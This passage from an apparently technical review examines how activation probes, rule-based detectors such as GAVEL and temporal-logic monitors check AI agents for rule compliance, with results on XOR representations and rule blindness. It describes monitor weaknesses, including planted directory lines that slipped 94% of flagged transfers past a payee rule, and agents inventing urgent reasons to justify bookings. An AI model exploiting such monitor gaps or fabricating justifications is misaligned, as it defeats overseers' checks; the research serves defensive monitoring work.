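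Their main experiment tests subject–verb agreement in English. A subject and a verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, and no hyperplane on two conditions can represent this "both or neither" pattern. They paired subjects and verbs from different sentences and ran them through three small Pythia language models. The classifiers received the scores of 30 linear probes for grammatical properties of each word, and a second set of tests used the raw activations. The table gives AUROC.

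| Input and classifier | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores, linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Probe scores, all degree-2 products | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Probe scores, one product of two weighted sums | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |
| Raw activations, linear | 0.677 | 0.639 | 0.636 |
| Raw activations, degree 2 | 0.703 | 0.694 | 0.723 |

On the probe scores, the best degree-2 classifier gained 16.8 to 20.0 points over the linear one. The version with all products did worse because it overfitted. With 1,830 features and only 4,000 training pairs, it fitted the training data almost perfectly but lost accuracy on new pairs.

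On raw activations, degree 2 gained only 3 to 9 points. The larger gains therefore depended on first identifying the relevant properties and training a probe for each. A team detecting violations of "if a then b" from raw activations might see a gain closer to 3 to 9 points.

### Harm categories as a stand-in for rule sets

Apart from the agreement task, most of this evidence comes from harmful text. A list of 14 forbidden categories resembles a rule set, since a text is safe only if it belongs to none of them, but it is an unusually easy one. Each rule bans one condition outright, so a single hyperplane can represent the whole set by counting violations. If extra faces improve accuracy on harm data, the improvement must come from how the activations are arranged or how training went, not from the logic of the rules.

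The 14 categories also aren't very independent. Lee and Kondor found that probes for ten BeaverTails categories, including violence, hate speech and discrimination, had weights that pointed in similar directions. A classifier for one category may therefore partly detect harm in general. A classifier for the shop's rules can't rely on general harm in this way, because an agent may use the same words and tone whether it discloses account data to a verified customer or an unverified one. This fits the earlier finding by Sadhu and colleagues that directions fitted to safety data did no better than guessing, on average, on compliance data.

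Harm labels depend on unwritten standards too. The polynomial probe that Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, but ToxicChat labels the request harmless. The labels in the two datasets in effect follow different rules, and the probe had learned only those of WildGuardMix.

Lee and Kondor report one safety test that is closer to the shop's problem. They call it a policy mismatch when a model complies with a risky request or refuses a harmless one. Avoiding both means following two conditional rules, "if the request is risky, refuse" and "if you refuse, the request must be risky". A linear classifier given one score for risk and one for refusal detected mismatches with an AUROC of 0.906, and a degree-2 classifier given the same scores reached 0.976.

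The linear result is surprisingly good for an exclusive-or. With accurate scores and all four combinations equally common, a linear classifier would get 0.5, so some combinations were probably rare in the data, likely including needless refusals. Without needless refusals, a mismatch is just a risky request that the model didn't refuse, and one hyperplane can separate those cases from the rest. A linear monitor for the shop could do equally well on logs with few needless approvals, then miss an unverified disclosure in a conversation that also contained a needless approval.

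## The view that only single conditions are linear and the logic belongs outside

A single classifier has trouble with the shop's rules because it has to produce the whole verdict. The alternative is to detect each condition separately and combine the answers with ordinary code. Four detectors check for a large refund (a), an approval (b), a disclosure (c) and an identity check (d), and the code flags the conversation if a holds without b, or if c holds without d. If the detectors are right, the verdict is right for all sixteen combinations, including rare ones that may be missing from the typical logs used to train a classifier.

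Changing the rules also takes little work. If the shop decides that large refunds need an identity check too, it adds "a without d" to the code and needs no new labelled cases. The Safety Polytope also uses several detectors, but training determines what each of its faces detects, whereas here people choose the conditions. None of the fast detectors in the audit by Sadhu and colleagues took the text of a rule into account, and the detectors here don't have to.

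*ActivationReasoning* (2025) describes one system of this kind. The system compares a model's activation score for each concept with a threshold to produce a true-or-false proposition, then applies explicit logic to the propositions. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested another, GAVEL, in more detail.

### How GAVEL works

GAVEL's conditions are 23 "cognitive elements", things the monitored model might be doing or discussing, such as making a threat, telling someone to click a link, or talking about taxes.

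1. For each element, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 300 short texts that express it. They give each text to the monitored model with an instruction to think about the element while revising the text, and record the activations as the model writes. This works better than feeding in the texts alone.
2. A detector trained on these recordings processes the activations in segments of five tokens and outputs a probability for every element. Several elements can have high probabilities at once.
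3. A presence vector has one coordinate per element, equal to 1 if the detector found that element anywhere in a window of recent tokens. The window usually covers the whole conversation.
4. A rule is a formula over the presence vector, built from "and", "or" and "not". When it becomes true, the system can stop the model, substitute a prepared reply or steer the activations.

The detector in step 2 is a recurrent neural network with three layers of 256 units, so it isn't linear. GAVEL therefore supports detecting conditions separately, but not the claim that a hyperplane can detect each one.

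The phishing rule fires when the model is creating content and at least one of three elements is also present: telling someone to click, telling someone to provide information, or having personal information as a topic. It fires when the model drafts an email urging the reader to click a link, but not when the model tells a user which button to click in a spreadsheet, because the model isn't creating content.

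One hyperplane on the presence vector could replace this formula, with 3 points for creating content, 1 for each of the other elements, and an alarm at 4 points or more. A single hyperplane could replace each of eight of GAVEL's nine rules, because they are nested functions. The exception is the rule for romance scams, which requires emotional engagement, at least one item from a list of eight (such as a request to send something), and either trust-building or posing as a human. The midpoint test rules out a hyperplane for this rule because it has two separate "or" groups and both must be met.

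A single hyperplane can't separate compliance with all nine rules from violation either. Creating content about elections breaks one rule, and making threats about taxes breaks another. If we swap the topics, creating content about taxes and making threats about elections break none of the nine. The two pairs of presence vectors have the same sum, so no hyperplane can put both violations on one side and both compliant cases on the other.

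None of GAVEL's nine rules uses "not", although the syntax allows it. The shop's "if a then b" rules need "not", so GAVEL's results don't cover rules of that form.

### How well it detects violations

Rozenfeld and colleagues used GAVEL to monitor Mistral-7B and compared it with a classifier trained on the same model's activations to recognise whole categories of misuse. For each of nine kinds of misuse, they generated 150 conversations that break the rule and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. They used 50 of the 150 rule-breaking conversations to set thresholds.

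| Test conversations | Balanced accuracy, GAVEL | Balanced accuracy, classifier | False alarms, GAVEL | False alarms, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0% | 35% |
| Election propaganda | 0.98 | 0.75 | 2% | 12% |
| Tax scams | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2% | 1% |
| All nine categories (average) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0% | 7% |
| Ordinary chatbot conversations (UltraChat) | – | – | 8.8% | 3% |
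| Everyday dialogues (DialogSum) | – | – | 0.8% | 0% |

GAVEL caught 95% of the phishing conversations. Its lead comes almost entirely from phishing and elections. In the other seven categories, the average difference is less than one percentage point.

The classifier was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on 9,000 misuse dialogues and no harmless ones. It had little chance to learn how a harmless conversation about passwords differs from phishing. A classifier trained on both kinds might have closed the gap. GAVEL needs no harmless examples to train its detector, which is a practical advantage, but it raised more false alarms than the classifier on the ordinary conversations in the last two rows.

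### What the presence vector forgets

The presence vector, like a count of events, doesn't record order, so a formula applied at the end can't distinguish VD (an identity check, then a disclosure) from DV. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves more generally that if two histories produce the same observations but require different verdicts, no monitor relying on those observations can return the correct verdict for both.

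GAVEL evaluates its formulas after every token, which happens to let it detect violations of the disclosure rule. In DV, "D and not V" fires after D appears and before V does, whereas in VD it never fires. The formula doesn't remember the order, but the alarm preserves it as long as nobody resets it.

This doesn't work for the ban on marketing messages (M) after a customer withdraws consent (W). With a window that covers the whole conversation, the presence vector goes from "only W" to "both" on the trace WM, and from "only M" to "both" on MW. Since both traces end in the same vector, a formula that fires on WM but not on MW would have to fire on "only W", even though withdrawing consent breaks no rule. Adding a coordinate for "a message is going out now" would fix this, as would replacing the formula with a monitor. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave better handling of time to future work.

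### Combining the scores of five probes

In a smaller version of their subject–verb agreement test, Lee and Kondor trained five probes on Pythia-410m, one each for part of speech, number, tense, punctuation and grammatical role. Unlike GAVEL's detector, these probes were linear. Lee and Kondor compared several ways of deciding whether the subject and verb agree in number.

| Input | Method | Balanced accuracy |
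|---|---|---|
| Probe scores | Fixed rule on yes-or-no answers | 0.805 |
| Probe scores | Linear | 0.705 |
| Probe scores | Quadratic | 0.863 |
| Raw activations | Linear | 0.695 |
| Raw activations | Linear, plus products of matching coordinates | 0.730 |
| Activations reduced to about 29 directions that the probes use | Quadratic | 0.746 |

The fixed rule, which needed no training of its own, beat both linear methods. On a "both or neither" condition such as agreement, a hyperplane can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. When all four are equally common, that gives a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and the linear methods came fairly close to it.

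The fixed rule's mistakes must come from the probes, because its logic is correct. If each probe reading of a word's number were wrong 11% of the time, independently, the rule would be right about 80.5% of the time. (It is also right when both readings are wrong, since the errors cancel.)

The quadratic method did best, probably because it used the size of the scores as well as their signs. Suppose the subject scores +3 for plural and the verb scores −0.1. The fixed rule treats this the same as +3 and −3, but the products of the scores, −0.3 and −9, show that the first disagreement is much less certain. So this experiment supports detecting conditions first and combining them afterwards, but it favours a learned combination of scores over strict logic on yes-or-no answers.

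The advantage over a linear combination depends on the rule. A single hyperplane can represent "this word is a noun, singular and a subject". For that rule, a linear classifier on the probe scores had an AUROC of 0.973 on the same model, and a degree-2 classifier raised it only to 0.987.

### Monitors on tool calls

Software already records an agent's tool calls, so many conditions need no detector. Several groups have applied runtime verification to agents, which means checking a running system against a formal specification. Kamath and colleagues write ordering rules in a language with predicates such as Before, After, Forall and Exists, and enforce them while the agent is still generating a tool call.

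*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) translates written manuals into temporal logic. One example, a business travel manual, forbids any booking until the agent has checked the distance. This rule has the same form as "verify before disclose". The monitor tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. A second component checks the arguments of each call, for example to determine whether the agent may book business class.

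An agent told only that its call was blocked may keep trying the same call. MENTOR therefore also identifies calls that would bring the task closer to completion and recommends one. Across eight domains, it raised the compliance of small open-weight models above that of proprietary models running without it.

Blocking is less reliable on its own. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested a monitor that blocks a forbidden call once and warns the agent, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. Compliance improved on five of seven models, with the largest gains on the weakest, and fell slightly on two strong ones. A stricter version that could end the run after repeated violations was the worst of the three settings for four of the seven models, because the agent had no chance to recover. Some rules can't be enforced call by call. For example, if every search must eventually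 lead to a citation, the monitor can't establish a violation until the agent has finished.

### Rules that need facts the trace lacks

A monitor's accuracy depends on the quality of the record it works from. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed existing logs of agents under attack through an unmodified temporal-logic monitor. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval or something similar before a risky type of action, such as deleting data, sending it outside the organisation or paying money.

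The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in one collection, STAC. In another, AgentDojo, they flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless runs. The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals, so the rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" flags every transfer. A list of risky verbs would have flagged the same runs. In the banking tasks, where paying people is the agent's normal work, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

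Results improved when a rule used history that the logs did contain. One such rule allows a transfer only if the payee has already appeared in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, it cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison had only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell across 700 runs from many models.

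At first, planting one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker got 94% of the flagged transfers past the payee rule. The researchers then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. Ferrando similarly points out that a model's statement that someone approved an action isn't evidence that anyone did.

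The missing approvals are a fault of these logs more than of monitoring. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message and cannot approve anything afterward. τ-bench is a set of customer-service tasks with about seven user messages per conversation. In 52.5% of its recorded conversations, the customer gives permission before the agent makes a change. Kekatos and colleagues propose a log format with twelve fields per event, including the time, an approval number, and the state before and after.

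None of τ-bench's 26 tools records that permission. It appears only in the customer's messages, so a monitor would need a detector to find it. A monitor would also need a detector for violations that consist of saying the wrong thing. On R-Judge, a benchmark in which most unsafe cases involve privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice, the five rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Activation detectors can therefore supply the conditions that tool logs leave out, while monitors keep track of their order.

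### How detector errors add up

The main objection is that every detector adds its own mistakes. Suppose a compliance system has ten detectors, any one of which can flag a case, and each raises a false alarm on 2% of compliant cases. If the errors are independent, all ten are right about a compliant case with probability 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817, so the system flags 18.3% of compliant cases. With 37 detectors, it would flag more than half. To keep the system's false alarm rate at 2%, each of the ten detectors could raise false alarms on only about 0.2% of compliant cases.

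Long conversations make this worse if a single detection permanently marks a condition as present. A detector that errs independently on one token in 10,000 would wrongly report its condition in 18% of conversations with 2,000 tokens.

The independence assumption is close to the worst case, because the total can never exceed 20%. If the ten detectors always made their mistakes on the same cases, the total would be 2%. Real detectors that share a model's activations probably fall in between.

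The logic also changes how errors combine. With the same 2% error rate, GAVEL's phishing rule would fire by mistake on 0.12% of conversations in which none of its elements is present, because two detectors have to be wrong together. But if the model is creating content, an error by any one of the three other detectors is enough to trigger the rule, and the rate rises to 5.9%. Chatbot users often ask for written content, which may partly explain why GAVEL raised false alarms on 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations. Requiring several elements also makes a rule miss more violations. If each detector finds its element in 95% of the cases where it is present, a rule that needs three elements catches 86% of violations.

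For a rule of the form "if a then b", failing to detect b when a is true causes a false alarm. If the shop's detector overlooks 5% of identity checks, the system wrongly flags 5% of disclosures to verified customers. The shop can avoid such errors by using its own records wherever they exist. If its database contains both the refund amount and the manager's approval, the system can check the refund rule without a detector.

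It also helps to keep the scores. In addition to applying yes-or-no rules, GAVEL can score a rule continuously by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of its required elements. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5, so strong evidence for one element compensates less for the absence of another. An operator can then set one threshold for the whole rule. Any remaining errors should be compared with those of a classifier that gives the verdict directly, which can also be large, as the 35% false alarm rate on phishing shows.

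### Writing vague rules as conditions

Someone also has to turn the rules into formulas, and Anand and colleagues cite research showing that this is difficult even for experts. Rozenfeld and colleagues give their phishing rule in two forms that don't match. The readable version includes telling the user to grant access, where the formula instead has the element for telling the user to provide information.

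A formula can also be precise and still too broad. GAVEL's election rule is "creating content and electoral politics", which would cover a school essay about voting. GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless election conversations when given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, and none without them. GAVEL flagged 1% in the same comparison, so its detectors may have learned something narrower than the names of the elements suggest. That would help accuracy but weaken the claim that anyone can see from the formula what the system detects.

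Rozenfeld and colleagues reply that safety-critical uses need exact definitions that people can inspect, and that a shared library of elements and rules would spread the work of writing them. They also built a tool that writes the elements and rules automatically. Without manual adjustment, these caught 97% of the political-risk cases in one outside dataset but only 76% of the phishing cases in another.

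Anand and colleagues use a loop of language models. One translates the manual into formulas, another writes example traces and labels them as compliant or not, and a program reports where the formulas and labels disagree. A third model resolves the disagreements by checking the manual. The researchers say that agreement is some evidence of a correct translation but not proof, and the models could also misread the manual in the same way.

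Some conditions stay vague however carefully people write the formula. The travel manual allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. A database lookup can settle the second condition, but the first requires judgement, and in the researchers' tests agents often invented an urgent reason. A rule such as "treat customers with respect" doesn't break down into simpler conditions, so even with the logic moved outside the model, the detector still has to judge whether the whole rule was followed.

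## Whether models compute combinations of conditions: XOR and if-then-else experiments

Logic outside the model is unnecessary if the model has already combined the conditions in its activations. If linear probes can detect each of the shop's four conditions, they can also detect threshold functions such as "a and b", "a or b" and "if a then b" without further computation by the model. As the midpoint test showed, they can detect exclusive-or, or compliance with both rules, only if the activations contain more than a separate contribution from each condition. In that case, either the model has computed the combination, or its layers have mixed the conditions nonlinearly while computing something else.

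Extra dimensions alone don't let a linear probe tell whether two inputs match. Lee and Kondor mapped two yes-or-no inputs into 64 dimensions with a random affine map and trained probes to detect whether the inputs matched. The linear probe scored 0.501, which is chance, and the quadratic probe scored 1.000.

### What one exclusive-or adds

Let x be 1 when exactly one of a and b holds, and 0 otherwise. Then

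ab = (a + b − x)/2.

Every one of the 16 functions of two conditions is a weighted sum of a, b, ab and a constant. If a model's activations provide a, b and x as coordinates, all 16 are therefore linear. Let y be the exclusive-or of c and d. The number of violations of the shop's two rules is then

(a − b + x + c − d + y)/2,

and a case complies exactly when this is below 1/2. So two exclusive-ors, added to the four conditions, are enough to give the shop's rules a linear boundary.

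A model that stored "a and b" as a separate coordinate, instead of the exclusive-or x, would provide the same access, because x = a + b − 2ab. Rules with more conditions can need more coordinates. An arbitrary function of three conditions may need all three pairwise exclusive-ors and the three-way one.

### Marks's experiments

The best-known evidence that models represent such combinations comes from Marks (2024), *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*. Rohin Shah had suggested that a language model that linearly represents two features also linearly represents their exclusive-or (XOR), even when the XOR has no obvious use. Shah meant this for a particular setting. Marks found the idea absurd and tested a more general version to disprove it.

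The data were 1,500 statements about where cities are, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand", and 1,500 negated versions. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Each text had three yes-or-no features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. Marks trained the probes on Llama-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop, using 80% of the texts for training and the other 20% for testing. Testing on new texts is essential because, by Cover's theorem, a perfect fit to 2,400 training texts in 5,120 dimensions is uninformative.

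A probe for a plain "or" already scores 75% on exclusive-or, so a good score has to be well above that. Marks's probes were perfect or nearly perfect on every exclusive-or tested, including "Alice" with "not", which has no natural meaning that would be useful for a model to track. Memorising the statements wouldn't have helped with that one, because each statement and its negation had the same speaker and so opposite labels.

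Marks got the same result with the names at the end of the text, and with randomly generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". In another test, Marks subtracted the negated statements' average activation from each negated statement's activation, and did the same for the statements without negation. Linear probes could then no longer detect negation, but they could still detect its exclusive-or with each of the other two features.

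Attempts to repeat the result have been informal and mixed. In the discussion of Marks's post, one researcher tested an internal model on Amazon reviews prefixed with "Alice" or "Bob", using the name and the review's sentiment as the two features. Probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each feature but reached at most 75% on the exclusive-or, no better than a plain "or". Others found that probes on Pythia-70M, a very small model, passed 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training. The finding may therefore depend on the model, the layer and how simple the texts are.

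### Deliberate computation or incidental mixing

One explanation is that many layers of nonlinear processing in thousands of dimensions make almost any combination readable by a linear probe. Marks tested this by shuffling the weights within each of the model's parameter tensors. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", since a word still has the same embedding every time it appears, but probes for their exclusive-or no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. So detecting the exclusive-or more accurately depends on something the model learned.

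Even so, the model may not have learned to compute the exclusive-or specifically. In a small follow-up experiment, another researcher passed artificial yes-or-no features through ten random layers. The exclusive-or became readable only when the input contained many copies of each feature. Trained models often store information redundantly, and shuffling could destroy that redundancy.

Marks gave the most weight to a different kind of accident. It is useful for a model to compute some features that depend on two conditions together, such as whether a first name and a surname belong to the same famous person. Many such features might each be slightly related to "Alice and not", and a probe could add up their weak signals. Marks had doubts about this too, because near-perfect accuracy would require either very many such features or very clean ones. Another suggestion was interference. If the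 same attention heads carry both facts, the presence of one may slightly change how the model writes the other, and a probe can use any systematic difference.

In support of deliberate computation, Shah pointed out that combining a feature with "not" is close to what a model must do to handle negation. A model might also compute many combinations early in case later layers need them. It is harder to believe that a model would deliberately compute the combination of "true" and "banana".

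The toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025) computes "and" for pairs of inputs, and as a by-product, exclusive-or can be read linearly from the same neurons. By the paper's formulas, the weight vector for exclusive-or is about 2.4 times as long as the one for a single input, so the margin is correspondingly smaller. Marks's data had a similar pattern. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" was mainly on the first and "Alice" on the third, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

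The most general form of the claim can't be true for many features. If the exclusive-or of any two readable features were also readable, then repeating the step would make the exclusive-or of any larger set readable too. If all combinations of the features can occur, Forster's bound implies that this would take more than Llama-2-13B's 5,120 dimensions for as few as 25 features. So a model gives linear access to at most some combinations, and nobody has a reliable way to predict which. A shop can't assume that the pair it needs, such as "disclosure" and "identity check", is among them.

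### A side effect on probes for single conditions

Readable exclusive-ors would also cause a problem for detectors of single conditions. Suppose a shop trains a probe for "identity was verified" only on conversations without a large refund. In those conversations, "verified" and "exactly one of verified and large refund" always have the same value, so the probe will use the directions for both. In conversations with a large refund, the two always have opposite values, and if the directions are equally strong, the probe does no better than chance.

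If the activations vary twice as much along the direction for "verified", the probe still classifies conversations with a large refund correctly, but by a smaller margin. Using the difference of class means, the two contributions are 4 and 1 in training, for a total of 5, and 4 and −1 in conversations with a large refund, for a total of 3. This may be why probes often generalise reasonably well in practice. In Marks's experiments, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, but transfer from plain statements to negated ones was noticeably worse. The remedy is to vary the other conditions in the training data, even those that seem unrelated to the rule.

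### If-then-else rules in the prompt

Llama's task did not depend on the speaker's name or the word "not", but in *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied a combination that the model needs for its answer. Their prompts gave a rule, "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", then eight worked examples and a new number.

They used activation patching. One layer at a time, they copied the last-token activation from another run (the donor) into a run with the standard rule and a number above 5, then checked whether the answer changed. The table shows their four prompts and how each should affect the answer, depending on what the copied layer contains.

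| Prompt | Rule | Above 5? | Its own answer | Result if the layer holds the condition | Result if the layer holds the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | standard | yes | dog | dog | dog |
| Outcome donor | standard | no | cat | cat | cat |
| Mapping donor | swapped | yes | cat | dog | cat |
| Null donor | swapped | no | dog | cat | dog |

The right answer is "dog" when the rule is standard and the number is above 5, or when neither is true, so the model can't get all four prompts right without combining the two facts nonlinearly. The analysis kept only items on which the model got all four right.

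Thavarasa and Sukumar tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, with the answer words always in English. Accuracy on the basic task was between 92.6% and 100% across the 18 combinations of model and language. They set the criterion in advance. At the layer where the outcome donor changed the answer most often, the null donor had to change the answer at least 60% of the time and the mapping donor at most 20%.

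Seventeen of the 18 combinations passed. The outcome donor changed the answer in 96–100% of cases at that layer, and the mapping donor in 0–2%. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where the null donor scored 57%, but that combination passed at a slightly earlier layer. So a band of middle layers encodes whether the condition holds, regardless of which answer the rule assigns to it.

In English, the change from condition to answer was abrupt in Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. Up to layer 22, the patched answer followed the condition. From layer 23 on, it followed the answer word, and the mapping donor changed 99% of answers while the null donor changed none. In the middle band of layers, copying only a learned "truth" direction, not the whole activation, produced 67% of the full shift between the two answers, compared with 3% for a random direction.

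The same band appeared for other conditions, including whether a letter is a vowel and whether a number is 2, 3, 5 or 7. No single cut-off separates those four numbers from the rest, so the model had already done some nonlinear computation to evaluate that condition. The pattern also held on Gemma-3-4B when the answers were "block" and "allow" or "flag" and "approve", which a company's policy might use.

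### From the condition to the answer

The researchers then looked for a component that turns the condition into an answer whatever the answer words are. They trained a subspace of one to eight dimensions, at the layer where the answer first appears, so that swapping its contents between runs would swap "dog" and "cat". The swap worked on 100% of new items in all three models but on at most 1.3% when the answer words were "fox" and "owl", so the perfect score is not strong evidence of a general routing mechanism.

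The subspace is specific to the words, but not to the language of the rule. In Gemma-3-4B, the subspace learned in English swapped "dog" and "cat" in Tamil and Chinese prompts at least 97% of the time. Training on "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow" together didn't produce a general subspace either. The resulting subspace worked perfectly on both pairs, failed on "fox"/"owl", and worked partially and erratically on "flag"/"approve", whose words resemble "block"/"allow". These tests could have missed a nonlinear mechanism, or one elsewhere in the network.

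Neither stage therefore offers a compliance monitor an obvious single boundary for many conditional rules. For example, one department's rule might be "if the order exceeds the limit, block it, otherwise approve it", while another department reverses the two actions. A hyperplane in the middle band would detect orders above the limit in both departments, but the correct action would differ. A hyperplane in the later layers would track the action, but the evidence suggests that it might fail if a department wrote "decline" instead of "block". Asking the model to judge every rule with the same words, such as "yes" and "no", would avoid the vocabulary problem, but the monitor would still depend on the model judging correctly.

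Even the condition may not have one boundary that works for every rule. Thavarasa and Sukumar found the middle band separately for each condition and didn't test whether the direction for "above 5" also works for "is a vowel". They also left compound conditions for later work, so their experiment doesn't cover the shop's two rules together.

### Instruction vectors

An instruction can be easy to identify with a linear probe even though its effect on the model is nonlinear. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied the activations at the last token of an instruction in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. These "instruction vectors" form before the model reads the question. A linear probe could tell which of several tasks an instruction described with more than 98% accuracy, across about 200 rewordings of each. (Different tasks also tend to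 use different words, which makes this easier.)

To measure the vectors' effect, the researchers gave a model a question without its instruction, put a filler token in front, and replaced the filler's activations with those of the instruction. On "can this animal fly?", replacing them at layers 3 and 7 together improved the right answer's rank by more than the sum of the improvements from replacing them at each layer alone. The researchers found this pattern, which they call superadditivity, in all the models and tasks they tested. Part of the pattern could come from their main measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank, which rises by 0.09 when the answer moves from 100th place to 10th but by 0.9 when it moves from 10th to 1st. But they also saw superadditivity in the raw output scores.

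A monitor could therefore use a probe on such a vector to identify which instruction the model has received. The probe would not reliably measure how strongly the instruction affects the answer, because the effect of one layer depends on what the other layers contain. The tasks were also simple, with short answers, and the results may differ for a long policy.

How well a model combines two concepts may also depend on the angle between their directions. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, measured these angles and used them to predict which combinations a model would get wrong. Models combined concepts reliably when the directions were nearly perpendicular and tended to fail when they were close together. This held for artificial commands such as "jump twice", for questions that chain two facts, and for facts asked in different languages. So a model can struggle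 to use two conditions together even when each is readable on its own.

### Following many constraints at once

The effect of adding constraints is clearest in models' behaviour. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models writing tasks with 1 to 12 constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs or a forbidden letter, and checked every constraint with ordinary software. On average, the share of constraints that a response satisfied was close to 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹ for k constraints. The chance of satisfying all of them fell much faster as k grew.

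| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Individual constraints satisfied, with 8 in force | 40.7% |
| All 8 satisfied | 5.7% |
| All satisfied, with 11 in force | below 2% |
| Constraints at which the best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% for satisfying all | 7 |
| Models that fell below 50% with 3 constraints or fewer | 12 of 15 |

None of the 15 is a current flagship, so the newest models may cope with more.

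Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. The strongest correlations were between constraints that depend on the same thing, such as the number of sentences. The table's rate for satisfying all eight constraints is higher than the 0.08% that independence would predict from the average of 40.7%, probably mostly because that average covers very different models and constraints. Even with independent failures, a model that satisfied 80% of constraints would satisfy all eight 17% of the time, while a model at 40% would almost never do so.

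Asking models to plan first made no consistent difference. Letting them correct their work or taking the best of five attempts helped by only one or two constraints. Five attempts raised success by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, less than half the gain expected from independent attempts, so models tend to repeat the same failures on a given task.

Vasileva didn't probe any activations, so these results aren't evidence against a linear boundary. A model may write 48 words instead of 50 even if a hyperplane on its activations could detect the mistake. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap between activations and output for factual statements. In a 2024 study by Bürger and colleagues, linear probes for truth worked best on the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B and less well on later layers. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the model's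 activations lacked linearly readable information about the truth.

Because failures are nearly independent, breaking one constraint gives little information about whether a response has broken another. A monitor therefore can't rely on a general sign of carelessness and has to detect each kind of violation, either with separate detectors or with one boundary that responds to all of them.

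## Whether the verdict direction depends on the rule

A direction in activation space can separate compliant cases from violating ones without using the rule, because violations often sound bad. If a company kept personal data for 400 days, such a direction would give the case the same score under a 90-day limit as under a 500-day limit, even though the company violated only the first.

This may be tolerable in a monitor for one fixed rule set, but it is a serious fault if the rules change or if the violations are polite and routine, like telling an unverified customer where a parcel is. Sadhu and colleagues call this fault "rule blindness". They tested for it in the Internal Compliance Score, the direction from the average violating activation to the average compliant one.

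### Deleting and replacing the rule

Sadhu and colleagues changed the rule in the OmniCompliance cases, refitted the direction from scratch, and measured AUROC on new cases with the same change.

| Text | Internal Compliance Score | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|
| Right rule and scenario | 0.952 | 0.896 |
| Scenario only | 0.955 | 0.931 |
| Scenario with rules shuffled within the domain | 0.955 | – |
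| Scenario with a rule from another domain | 0.955 | – |
| Right rule only | 0.563 | 0.588 |

None of the 20 domains had a significant drop when the rule was missing or wrong. On four larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, deleting the rule lowered the average by at most 0.0035.

Refitting weakens this test because, if the scenario is enough to predict the verdict, a refitted direction can do without the rule even if the original direction used it. Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran another test with the original direction unchanged. They paired each of 208 scenarios once with a rule that permitted it and once with a rule that prohibited it. The direction's AUROC was 0.502, so it didn't respond to the rule in any useful way.

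A logistic probe trained on these pairs reached 0.874 on the same 1B model and 0.943 on Llama-3.1-8B. However, the prohibitive rule always appeared with a violation, so a probe could succeed by recognising prohibitive rules without using the scenario.

### Benchmarks that a bag of words can solve

Most public benchmarks can't reveal rule blindness, because simple word statistics already predict their labels. Sadhu and colleagues checked seven.

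| Benchmark | Bag of words | Internal Compliance Score |
|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 |
| SafePyramid | above 0.90 | 0.871 |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 |

They judge that the first four cannot test whether a detector uses the rule, and that CompliBench is borderline. The shortcuts differ between benchmarks. On DynaBench, the words of the transcript are enough to predict the labels. On SafePyramid, a detector that sees only the conversation scores exactly 0.500, while one that sees only the text of the rule scores more than 0.90, because some rules are broken much more often than others. Human experts labelled AIReg-Bench, but the style of the documents still predicts the labels.

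A bag-of-words classifier trained on DynaBench's separate training data did little better than chance on the test data, so the shortcut behind the 0.982 score relies on patterns within the test set.

### The crossed benchmark

To rule out these shortcuts, Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark from 200 templates in eight regulatory domains. Each template combines each of two rules with each of two scenarios, which gives four cases per template and 800 in total. A program assigns the verdicts by comparing numbers.

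In one template, a bank may run simplified checks on a dormant account if its balance is below a limit. The balance is $2,500 in both scenarios.

| Rule | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
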